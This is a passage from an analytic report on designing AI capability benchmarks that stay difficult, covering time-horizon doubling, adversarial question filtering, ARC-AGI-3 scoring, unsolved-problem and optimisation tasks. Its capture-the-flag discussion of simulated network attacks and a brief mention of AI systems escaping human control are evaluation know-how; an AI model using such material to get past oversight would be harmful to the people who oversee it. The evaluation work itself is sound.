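| 89 days | 6 months | 690 hours | 11,800 hours |

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a suite that lasts two years needs tasks that take a person about two working years. If it doubles every 89 days, the tasks need to take nearly six. People could not finish tasks that long in time to provide a human baseline, so longer tasks alone are not a practical way to add more than about a year of headroom.

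The table also shows that an error in the doubling time affects the required task length much more than the time left. If a team expects a doubling time of seven months and it turns out to be 3.6 months, the team has about half the time it expected. But if it used the seven-month figure to design a suite to last two years, its tasks will be almost ten times too short.

Even estimates of the past doubling time depend on the tasks used. When METR enlarged its task suite and moved to new evaluation software in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. METR had already tested these models, and most of their new horizons were within the old margins of error. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had horizons under the old version, so a few changed values could shift the trend.

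Cotra made a forecast of this kind in January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She predicted 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up, and gave a 20% chance of a horizon above about 40 hours. By early March she thought she had been much too conservative. If the report of a 40-hour horizon is right, models reached roughly her 80th percentile before the end of the year. The older essay *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* used a four-month doubling time to predict month-long software tasks by the end of 2027. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in autumn 2026, the same doubling time would put month-long tasks at about the middle of 2027.

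A four-month doubling time would have given a good forecast from February 2026. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon grows to about 40 hours seven months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The forecast's accuracy is partly luck, because the 12-hour figure was very uncertain and METR had changed its tasks in between.

### How long three hard benchmarks have lasted

Many benchmarks have no human times, so the formula doesn't apply to them, but their past scores show how quickly headroom can disappear. The table covers three benchmarks that were very hard for models when released. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains the hardest FrontierMath problems. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out for itself. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert questions from many subjects.

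| Benchmark | Early best score | Score in September 2026 | Time between | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, on a corrected set | 14 months | about 6 weeks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7%, like for like | under 6 months | about 3 weeks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025) | 61.4% | about 19 months | about 6 months |

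The FrontierMath figures come from the technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), which also reported that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The tier had lasted 14 months, just above the minimum Black and colleagues recommend. The ARC Prize Foundation published the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Its September figure is for GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's standard harness. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed.

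All three September scores may already be out of date. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported that by late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and early users were praising Google's Gemini Neon.

The last column of the table uses odds, meaning the share of points a model gets divided by the share it misses. A score of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 50% is 1 to 1. Odds are useful because scores often follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. If horizons grow at a steady rate, METR's success curve implies that the odds on tasks of any length also grow at a steady rate. Doubling the odds raises a score of 0.5% to 1%, a score of 50% to 67%, and a score of 98% to 99%.

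ARC-AGI-3 scores followed this pattern closely. The best score rose from 0.50% to 30.16% in about four months, with Claude Opus 5 setting the higher score in July. A straight line through those two results predicts about 40% for early September, while odds that double at a constant rate predict about 65%. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7%. If the odds kept doubling every three weeks, the best score would pass 90% less than eight months after the benchmark's launch.

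Three results are too few to establish a general rule, and the method is unreliable for scores near zero. On the original 50 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, a score of 5% meant two or three solved problems, and one lucky solution would have changed the odds by a third or more. Still, the pattern shows why a very low score is weak evidence that a benchmark will last. In March, models had almost all of ARC-AGI-3's points left to gain, and by September they had gained well over half of them.

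Models initially scored much higher on Humanity's Last Exam than on the other two, but it has lasted longer. This may be because its questions vary more in difficulty and subject, so models don't learn to answer most of them at once. The average score doesn't show which questions models still get wrong, so evaluators who care about a particular danger would need to know whether the remaining 39% includes anything relevant to it.

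### When the trend changes

A forecast based on past growth fails if growth speeds up or slows down. METR reported in November 2026 that progress had sped up at Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in developing new models, though it considered that estimate very uncertain.

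If progress on a suite sped up by the same amount, a 12-month forecast based on the older rate would shrink to just over six months, or between four and eight. Applying the figure this directly is questionable because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the result. A team that uses a recent four-month doubling time may also have already counted some of this acceleration.

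Growth could also slow, for example if developers ran short of computing power or data. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the following 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Forecasters can't tell from the past trend when a slowdown will begin. As METR explains, the early part of an S-curve looks like steady exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different predictions of where the curve will level off.

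Headroom depends on the kind of task at least as much as on the date. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reports. The same generation of models could, however, complete a working week of well-defined software tasks.

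Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what models can do in real research. He relies mainly on figures from OpenAI, whose staff use agents for their daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026 the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

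A rough fit to those four numbers puts the agents' 50% horizon at a little under one hour in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon stays at around a quarter of an hour, although this estimate is far outside the range of the data. This supports Naam's claim that reliable performance on real work has improved much more slowly than the benchmark trend. METR's measurements could still be right, because OpenAI's tasks are messier and the company estimated both their length and the agents' success.

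With METR's November figures, the formula gives a suite of 32-hour tasks no time left. If the tasks were as messy as OpenAI's research work, it would give the suite about 19 months. OpenAI can estimate success on such work from how its own researchers use the agents, but an evaluation team would have to turn the work into tasks that other people can run and grade, without losing what makes it difficult.

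## Writing harder tasks whose answers are known

A task is easiest to grade when its author already knows the answer, because a program can check the model's answer against it. To make such a task hard, evaluators can ask for knowledge that few people have, assign work that takes days, link many steps together, or put the model in an unfamiliar environment. But each of these methods can also cause a model to fail even though it has the ability being tested.

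### Genuine and artificial difficulty

Adding more work to a task doesn't necessarily make it harder. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. A thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could each take one problem and finish the whole set in about an hour. Searching ten million words of text for a few facts can be divided in a similar way. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

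Requiring many correct answers still lowers scores. A model that gets each of those thousand problems right 99.9% of the time would get all of them right only 37% of the time. A test that requires every answer to be correct would therefore look very hard, though passing it takes only great reliability and the ability to solve hour-long problems.

A short task repeated many times can become one long task, but only if the solver has to use what it learned in earlier rounds. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests testing models on a series of card games such as Magic: The Gathering, because people get good at a game by playing it many times.

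Obscure facts are another doubtful source of difficulty. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A model could fail it because few texts mention the bone, and giving the model the right anatomy paper might remove most of the difficulty. But obscure knowledge is sometimes worth testing. If growing a virus depends on laboratory tricks that hardly anyone has written down, evaluators should want to know whether a model has learned them.

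A vague task is hard because nobody can tell what counts as success. If a grader passes only one of two experts who both did competent work, a model's failure on the same task is poor evidence of inability. Evaluators can hide a task's goal and still have a definite standard of success. For example, a game can have a fixed winning condition that players must discover for themselves, and evaluators can check that people do discover it.

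### Expert questions that current models get wrong

Adversarial filtering means keeping only the questions that a chosen set of current models gets wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, used it on questions from nearly 1,000 experts:

1. A contributor submits an original question with a worked solution. The answer is either a short phrase or number, or one of at least five options.
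2. Software puts the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If it has no image, o1-mini and o1-preview try it too. A short-answer question survives only if every model fails. A multiple-choice question survives if at most one model succeeds.
3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees score the question and suggest improvements.
4. The organisers and a group of trusted reviewers choose the final set.

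Contributors made over 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed the check against the models, and 2,500 reached the public set. The looser rule for multiple choice allows for lucky guesses. If six models guess among five options, at least one will be right 74% of the time, so requiring every model to be wrong would throw out most of the multiple-choice questions that the models couldn't answer.

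The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That is an average of $200 per question in the final set, excluding reviewers' time. Most questions won no prize, but anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

The resulting questions are hard for the models used in the filter but may be easier for other models of similar ability. Suppose two equally capable models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 450 of those are the same. Removing the questions the first model answers correctly leaves 400. The first model scores zero on those, while the second answers 150 of them and scores 37.5%. A new model can therefore appear to be a big advance merely because it makes different mistakes.

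Something like this may have happened at launch. OpenAI's o1, which was used to filter the questions, scored 7.8% on the text-only set, while o3-mini, which was not, scored 13.4%. The scores don't show how much of that gap the filter caused. The filtering models scored above zero because their answers vary between attempts and some of their guesses were right. Phan and colleagues kept the questions these models got right and warned that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

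Filtering also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. A model can match a wrong answer only by making the same mistake as the question's author, so nearly all of these questions get through. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and all of those got through, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or about 27%. Better filtering models make the problem worse because they remove more of the sound questions and leave the faulty ones.

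Reviewers were supposed to catch these errors, but they spent an estimated three to five minutes on each question and didn't have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After further checks, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set, and *HLE-Verified* (2026) confirmed only 668 of the 2,500 questions without revising them.

A model can fail some questions only because it lacks a tool. Reviewers were instructed to mark down questions that needed a large calculation or a computer program, since the filtering models couldn't use a calculator or run code. A later model with both tools could solve many of these questions without being any more capable, so they would add almost no headroom.

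A team that uses filtering should therefore have a second expert solve each surviving question without seeing the official answer. It should also leave the models used for filtering out of any ranking based on the resulting test. Neither step prevents later models from doing well on the test. When Phan and colleagues published the exam, they already thought it plausible that models would score above 50% by the end of 2025.

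### Problems that experts sort into tiers

Experts can instead judge a problem's difficulty before any model sees it, as in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Coefficient Giving describes the problems as unpublished and ranging from PhD level to open research questions. Open questions have no known answers, so a tier with an answer key has to stop just short of them.

Difficulty tiers show roughly how hard a problem a model can solve, which an average over mixed questions can hide. Because experts judge which tier a problem belongs in, a faulty question doesn't end up in the top tier merely because every model fails it. Bad answer keys can still mislead an evaluator if they cause most of the failures in the top tier, so it is important to check those answers against independent solutions too.

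The main constraint is specialists' time, and the harder the problem, the fewer people can write or check it. This keeps the hardest tier small. FrontierMath's Tier 4, for example, began with only 50 problems.

Experts may also misjudge what is hard for a model. A problem that takes a person years of reading to solve may be easy for a model trained on the same literature. A question that asks only for a short answer can also let the model skip the hardest part. In mathematics, for example, the model may work out a few small cases, spot the pattern and give the right number without proving that the pattern holds.

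A tier is more useful for safety decisions if it corresponds to something in the real world. Coefficient Giving asks for cybersecurity benchmarks that relate scores to what particular kinds of attacker can do. If a suite had one tier for the work of a lone criminal and another for the work of a well-funded state team, evaluators would understand much better what a model's first success in each tier meant.

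### Long tasks timed on people

METR has the best-known suite of tasks that are hard because they are long. The tasks come from HCAST (mostly software-based work), RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research problems), and a set of shorter software tasks. Whoever writes a task has to make it self-contained and define success clearly enough for a program to check. Contractors then try the task, with instructions to finish as fast as they can.

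The recorded length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. If two people take 16 and 64 hours, the recorded length is 32 hours, rather than the ordinary average of 40. The geometric mean reduces the influence of one very slow person, but two times that differ fourfold still leave a lot of doubt about the typical time. Ignoring unsuccessful attempts can also make a task look too short. If the fastest two of five people finish and the other three give up, the recorded length is based only on the two who finished.

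METR's task suite has few long tasks. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. The enlarged suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, of which 31 take at least eight hours, up from 14. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. If every estimate at the top of the suite is double the true time, the strongest models' horizons may be nearly double their true values as well.

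The tasks aren't all independent either. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that they belong to about 80 families of broadly similar tasks, with up to 20 in each. A model that learns to handle one family may therefore succeed at many tasks at once. Length is also only an approximate guide to how difficult a task is for models. METR thinks allowing for this is unlikely to move its results outside their existing margins of error, though it calls the effect unclear.

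### What human baselines cost

Timing people gets expensive as tasks get longer. If evaluators want to time two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, they need

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialist work, or about 19 months for one person working full-time. The total could easily exceed a million dollars. It reaches that figure at about $310 an hour for pay, recruitment and supervision, before anyone has paid for writing the tasks. And this assumes that every attempt succeeds. If half of them fail after taking just as long, getting two successful times per task takes 6,400 hours.

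The cost of timing people on tasks grows in proportion to the tasks' length. If models have a 40-hour horizon that doubles every four months, a suite needs 320-hour tasks to stay difficult for a year. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 32,000 hours and cost nearly $10 million at the same rate. Each attempt would also take eight working weeks, during which the models' horizon would grow by more than a third.

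Evaluators can save most of this money by timing a sample of the tasks and asking experts to estimate the rest. The sample should include some of the longest tasks, since those most affect the strongest models' results. The experts should make their estimates before they see any measured times, so evaluators can compare the two and correct for any consistent error in the estimates.

Choosing suitable people for a human baseline is as important as measuring how long they take. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists decisions such as how much expertise they need, whether they can use the internet, how long they get, and how to keep them motivated. The right choices depend on the risk being evaluated. If the concern is that a model could help novices, a baseline from professors doesn't show how much the model would help a novice.

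### Chains of dependent steps

In a capture-the-flag task, evaluators hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the agent has to find it. UK AISI uses the format extensively because a program can check the flag and because the tasks can be simple or involve many steps. To simulate an attack on a network, evaluators can link several computers so that breaking into each one yields the password or access needed for the next, and put the flag only on the last.

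Part of what makes a chain hard is that a single mistake can end the attempt. If an agent has the same chance of completing each step and can't recover from an error, its chance of reaching the end is that probability multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Success on each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

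An agent that completes 90% of steps will usually fail a 20-step chain, but one that makes a tenth as many mistakes will usually finish it. A chain of routine steps can therefore quickly become too easy as models improve. Agents that notice and fix their mistakes do better than the table suggests, and that ability is worth testing.

A chain of subtasks is a better test when the agent also has to work out the steps itself. Coefficient Giving wants high scores to require a model to identify the necessary subtasks, see how they relate and carry them out without supervision. Listing the steps in the instructions removes most of that difficulty. But even a well-designed chain may contain no step as hard as the most dangerous part of a real attack. The hardest tasks in Cybench, a set of multi-step security challenges, take people days, but Coefficient Giving notes that they don't directly test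 whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown software flaws.

If a computer early in a chain malfunctions, the model can't reach anything after it. An accidental shortcut to the flag, on the other hand, makes the task much easier than the designers intended. Someone needs to work through the whole route before the task is used and after every change, so long chains take a lot of work to maintain.

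A failure on a task with many steps is also hard to interpret. UK AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so an agent that gets stuck on a website at step two might have had no trouble with the next ten steps. Black and colleagues recommend testing each important step separately, as well as running the whole task once. The separate tests show which skills the agent has, and the full run shows whether it can combine them.

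### Unfamiliar environments

Long jobs and expert questions are hard for people too. The ARC Prize Foundation instead looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the foundation built the latest version of its benchmark, which consists of 135 small games.

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the available actions do, which object it controls and how to win. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help.

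The designers allowed tasks to require only knowledge that almost everyone has, such as that objects persist, that things fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". This removes obscure knowledge as a source of difficulty.

The designers rejected games that merely repeat one rule on a larger scale. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine ideas that the player has already met. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

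Software then played each game at random for up to a million moves, to confirm that random moves would not win any level after the first. The foundation also set a limit of one random win in 10,000 tries. The first level of one published game can be won at random once in 355 tries, but the designers accept some lucky wins on opening levels.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them independently finished every level on their first encounter with it. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that someone could solve each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. Many of the games were solved by six or more people.

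These tests were cheap because the games are short. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. If all 486 participants came once, their payments totalled at most about $83,000, or $200 per game for the 414 candidate games. By comparison, timing two people on a 32-hour task costs about $20,000 at the rate used earlier. The foundation also paid for a game studio and its own game engine.

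Even the $5 bonus led some participants to rush through the games and abandon the difficult ones to look for easy wins, so the foundation excluded their sessions.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a model against people

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes as well as the levels it finishes. The score for a completed level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the model's number of actions and *h* is the human baseline. To get *h*, the foundation ranks everyone who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the person in the middle, or the slower of the middle two. A model that needs twice as many actions as this person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

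An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A model that finishes the first four levels using twice as many actions as a human scores 25% on each. It has completed 80% of the levels, but its total score is only 25% × 10/15, or about 17%.

Models can earn extra credit on a level by beating the human baseline. The paper's text limits a level's score to 115%, but its formula squares the limit, which would allow 132%. In either case, a model can't score above 100% on a game or use extra credit to make up for levels it never finished.

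Low scores are easy to misread because the ratio is squared. Evaluators stop a model once it has used five times the usual human number of actions, so a completed level is worth at least about 4%. A model that completed the first two levels of every five-level game, using nearly that many actions on each, would score about 0.8%. The best score at launch was 0.50%, so that model could have completed quite a few levels.

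Higher scores are ambiguous too. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% could mean that it finished every level with about 26% more actions than people, or that it matched people on most levels and failed some of the last ones. The difference may matter for a safety decision, because an attacker often won't care about a few wasted moves. Evaluators should report the share of levels completed alongside the efficiency score.

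Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal computation is not counted, so a model can think at length before each move without losing points.

Researchers disagree about why models find these games hard. The foundation wanted to test reasoning rather than perception. In an experiment it cites, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness from Duke University and 97.1% with it, but 0% both ways on another game. The foundation concluded that models perceive the grid well enough and that the harness's strategies don't carry over to unfamiliar games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* claims the opposite in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3".

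The Duke experiment doesn't settle the question, because its harness let the model run Python code on its earlier observations, and code can extract patterns from a grid that the model reads badly. If perception is the main obstacle, presenting the games more clearly would raise scores even if the model planned no better, and much of the benchmark's difficulty would be artificial for anyone who wants to measure planning.

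Unfamiliar games are relevant to one serious danger, that an AI system could escape human control. Coefficient Giving includes rapid mastery of new adversarial environments among the abilities a system would need to do this. But a puzzle that people finish in eight minutes tests only a small part of that ability, so passing it wouldn't be enough to show that the danger is present.

### Checks before a task enters the suite

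The standard from Black and colleagues requires only proof that a model or a person can complete one sample from each category. A category of 50 tasks could meet this requirement even if 49 of them were impossible. For tasks beyond current models, the proof has to come from a person.

ARC-AGI-3's rule is much stricter, but having ten people try each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 16,000 hours of work. It would take less time to have a second expert follow the task author's solution from start to finish on every task. This check shows that the task works and that the grader accepts a correct result, though not that anyone could find the solution unaided.

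The standard recommends, but doesn't require, asking an expert how they would do the task. Experts often have their own tools and methods, and a job that looks like a week's work to the task's author may take an expert an afternoon. The standard should require this step for any task whose length is only an estimate, because otherwise evaluators could credit a model with far more ability than it has.

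Tasks with adjustable difficulty are also better by this standard. In a simulated network attack, evaluators could remove hints or add a defence that forces the agent to change its plan. Adding ten more computers with the same weakness would mostly add more of the same work. Evaluators could try each setting on a few skilled people to see whether the harder settings require a new idea or just more time.

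## Using tasks with no fixed top score

When a task has a known answer, the best a model can do is find it. Evaluators can instead set problems that nobody has solved, score how fast a program runs, generate puzzles of any size, or make models compete with one another. A better model can in principle always get a better result on these tasks, but all of these designs have limits in practice, and evaluators may not know where a limit is until scores stop rising.

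### Problems that nobody has solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and in August 2026 a catalogue kept by Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester listed 652 of them as unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures drawn from the ones Bloom considered most interesting and difficult. He chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

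There is no answer key, so a model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. The model can prove or disprove the conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. A separate program confirms that the proof concerns exactly the right statement and adds no assumptions. The statement could still be a bad translation of the original problem. AI wrote 18 of the 68 Lean statements, and Bloom reviewed those.

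Each model got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because the attempt cost $405. They had tracked Astra's spending using an older model's prices, so an attempt could cost almost twice the intended limit.

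Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none, which on its own is weak evidence that Astra is more capable. If Astra and another model were equally capable and solved two problems between them, Astra would get both about a quarter of the time. But Astra later solved the same two problems in all ten of its attempts at them, always for less than $300, so its successes were not luck. Each of the other models, however, had only one try at each problem.

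With larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra solved three more problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of reaching all five solutions at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The official score of 3% shows what Astra can do for $300 a problem, not the most it can do.

Lean makes the upper bound even less certain. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to rebuild a deep result that the written proof could cite. A model could make a major discovery and still score zero because it lacked the resources to translate the proof into Lean.

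The benchmark also has a maximum score of 68 problems or fewer, since some of the conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. That was a quarter of the benchmark, about two months after its launch.

### Why an unsolved problem works only once

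Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI addresses this by dropping any problem that someone solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the remaining problems. This is fair to the new model but changes the test. The 51 problems still unsolved in October exclude everything Astra had solved, so all five original models score zero on them. If a later model solves one, its progress will look like a sudden jump from zero, much as progress does when evaluators keep only the questions that current models get wrong.

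It is better to run several generations of models on a fresh batch of problems on the same day, with the same budget and harness, so that none can have seen a solution and all face the same difficulty. When the next generation arrives, evaluators need a new batch and should run the older models on it too. If they instead compare the new model's score with an old model's score on an earlier batch, they can't tell whether the new model is better or the problems are easier.

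First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has another way to avoid published solutions. Its contributors supply problems that they have solved but not published, so every problem has a solution. The first batch, *First Proof* (2026), consisted of ten questions with encrypted answers, and anyone could try them for a week. The attempts were hard to learn much from. For some problems, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* presented the attempt that people had selected as the best of several. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check and that it was sometimes unclear how much people had helped the AI.

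The organisers therefore ran the second batch themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), four AI systems each had 24 hours to solve ten problems, and 30 experts graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced them. At least two experts read each solution, so the batch required at least 78 reports, and the organisers would have to repeat this work for any new system. The experts found that AI solutions tended to spell out the routine steps and gloss over the hardest ones, so a quick reading would not have been enough to grade them.

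The ten problems leave little room to measure further improvement. For seven of them, at least one system produced an acceptable solution. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

The results also show that human effort is a poor predictor of which problems are difficult for models. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken its author about 27 hours over two weeks, but one system solved a problem about random processes that had taken a group of three mathematicians four to five weeks. Its new approach impressed the referees.

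Some unsolved problems ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a polynomial with a particular property. Epoch AI has a separate benchmark of 50 such problems, each with its own checking program. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution counts towards the headline result only after a mathematician confirms it. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 10–40% of these problems may have no solution of the required kind, which would put the highest possible score between 30 and 45. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

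### Scoring a speed or a loss

In an open-ended optimisation task, a model gets a working program and has to improve a number, such as the program's running time or a language model's loss (how badly it predicts text). METR's RE-Bench contains several tasks of this kind. It rescales results so that the starting program scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, so a model that beats the reference scores above 1.

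One of Anthropic's tasks is to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Anthropic's models achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025 and about a 52-fold one in April 2026. How impressive this improvement looks depends on the scale. The earlier model cut the running time by 67% and the later one cut only another 31% of the original time, but the later model's code ran about 17 times as fast as the earlier model's.

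Neither scale measures ability directly. On the kernel task that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4.6, an expert needs about seven hours to go from a 4-fold speed-up to a 200-fold one, and another 32 hours to reach 300-fold. Reporting only the speed-up would make the first, easier step look far bigger.

There is also a limit to how fast a program can run, because some of the work is unavoidable and the hardware can do only so many calculations per second. If a model can eliminate 98% of a program's running time but nothing can shorten the other 2%, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/0.02, or 50-fold. Anthropic's models have already passed 50-fold on its task, so the part that can't be shortened must be less than 2% of the running time. From May 2025 to April 2026, the speed-up doubled roughly every 2.7 months. Another 11 months at that rate would take it to about 900-fold, which the hardware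 may not allow. If scores then levelled off, evaluators would need to know the limit to tell whether the models had stopped improving or the program simply couldn't run any faster.

A language model's loss has a lower limit too, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model couldn't always guess the next word. Nobody knows exactly what that limit is.

### Comparing models with people on the NanoGPT speedrun

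One way to interpret a speed-up is to estimate what it would cost to get the same improvement from people. METR (2026) did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, in 82 steps. Saving one minute would have cut the original time by about 2%, but would cut the current time by more than half.

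METR interviewed two prolific contestants and estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or very roughly $2,500. This cost seems to have stayed fairly stable since January 2025, which surprised METR because improvements usually get harder to find. This stability makes equal percentage gains more comparable on this task than on Anthropic's kernel task.

METR then defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human experts would make the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget, and the same pattern appears on RE-Bench. Six agent runs on the speedrun, each starting from a record set in March 2026, gave horizons between zero and $3,000. At $2,500 per 1% speed-up, the highest horizon corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.2%.

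Some of the apparent progress was noise. Runs with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to improve the code, but the gains disappeared when METR timed the final versions again. Noise can easily produce such gains. Suppose timings of the same program vary with a standard deviation of 0.5%. If an agent tries 100 changes that don't affect speed and keeps the fastest result, it will on average appear to have gained about 1.25%, worth some $3,000 of human labour. Evaluators should time the final program again several times and report only the new timings.

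Scores also depend on the time allowed. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest, in which lower scores are better. After 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro led GPT-5.6 Sol by 3,100 to 3,160. Sol's best score was better than Sol Pro's (3,042 against 3,058), but the company lists 6.1 days for Sol and only 3.4 for Sol Pro. An open-ended score should be reported with its time limit, and preferably for several time limits.

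The expenditure horizon also has a ceiling. If agents become better value than people at every budget, the two curves never cross and the horizon no longer exists. Evaluators could still report how much an agent spends to gain another 1%, but they would lose the comparison with people.

These tasks are also hard to reuse. METR wants a starting point recent enough that the model hasn't learned later improvements in training, but old enough that other agents hadn't already found the easy improvements. As more contestants use AI, fewer starting points will meet both conditions.

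### Puzzles with a difficulty setting

A program can generate an unlimited supply of puzzles and make each one as large as evaluators like. But larger puzzles may not require more of the skill the evaluators want to test.

The Tower of Hanoi is a good example. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, but the same short rule works for any number of disks. Suppose a model knows the rule perfectly and writes down each move correctly 99.9% of the time:

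| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The score collapses even though the model plans equally well throughout. Evaluators who thought they were measuring planning would actually be measuring how long the model can copy out a pattern without making a mistake.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. Accuracy fell to zero on the larger versions, which the researchers took as evidence of a limit to the models' reasoning. The number of disks alone was a poor measure of difficulty, but the length of the solution can't explain all of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on five disks, which takes 31 moves, yet failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11.

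In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out a worse fault in the river-crossing puzzles. The larger ones were impossible to solve because the boat was too small for the number of people. Anyone who generates puzzles automatically should run a solver on each one first, or build each puzzle backwards from a known solution.

Allowing the model to write code removes the copying problem, but it may also remove the difficulty. A few lines of code can solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, so a model that can write them passes every level. Some other puzzles have no known shortcut, and their larger versions mostly test how much computing power the model can use. A better way to raise the difficulty is to add something new to work out, such as a rule that interacts with the existing ones, while keeping the solution about the same length.

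### Opponents and simulated businesses

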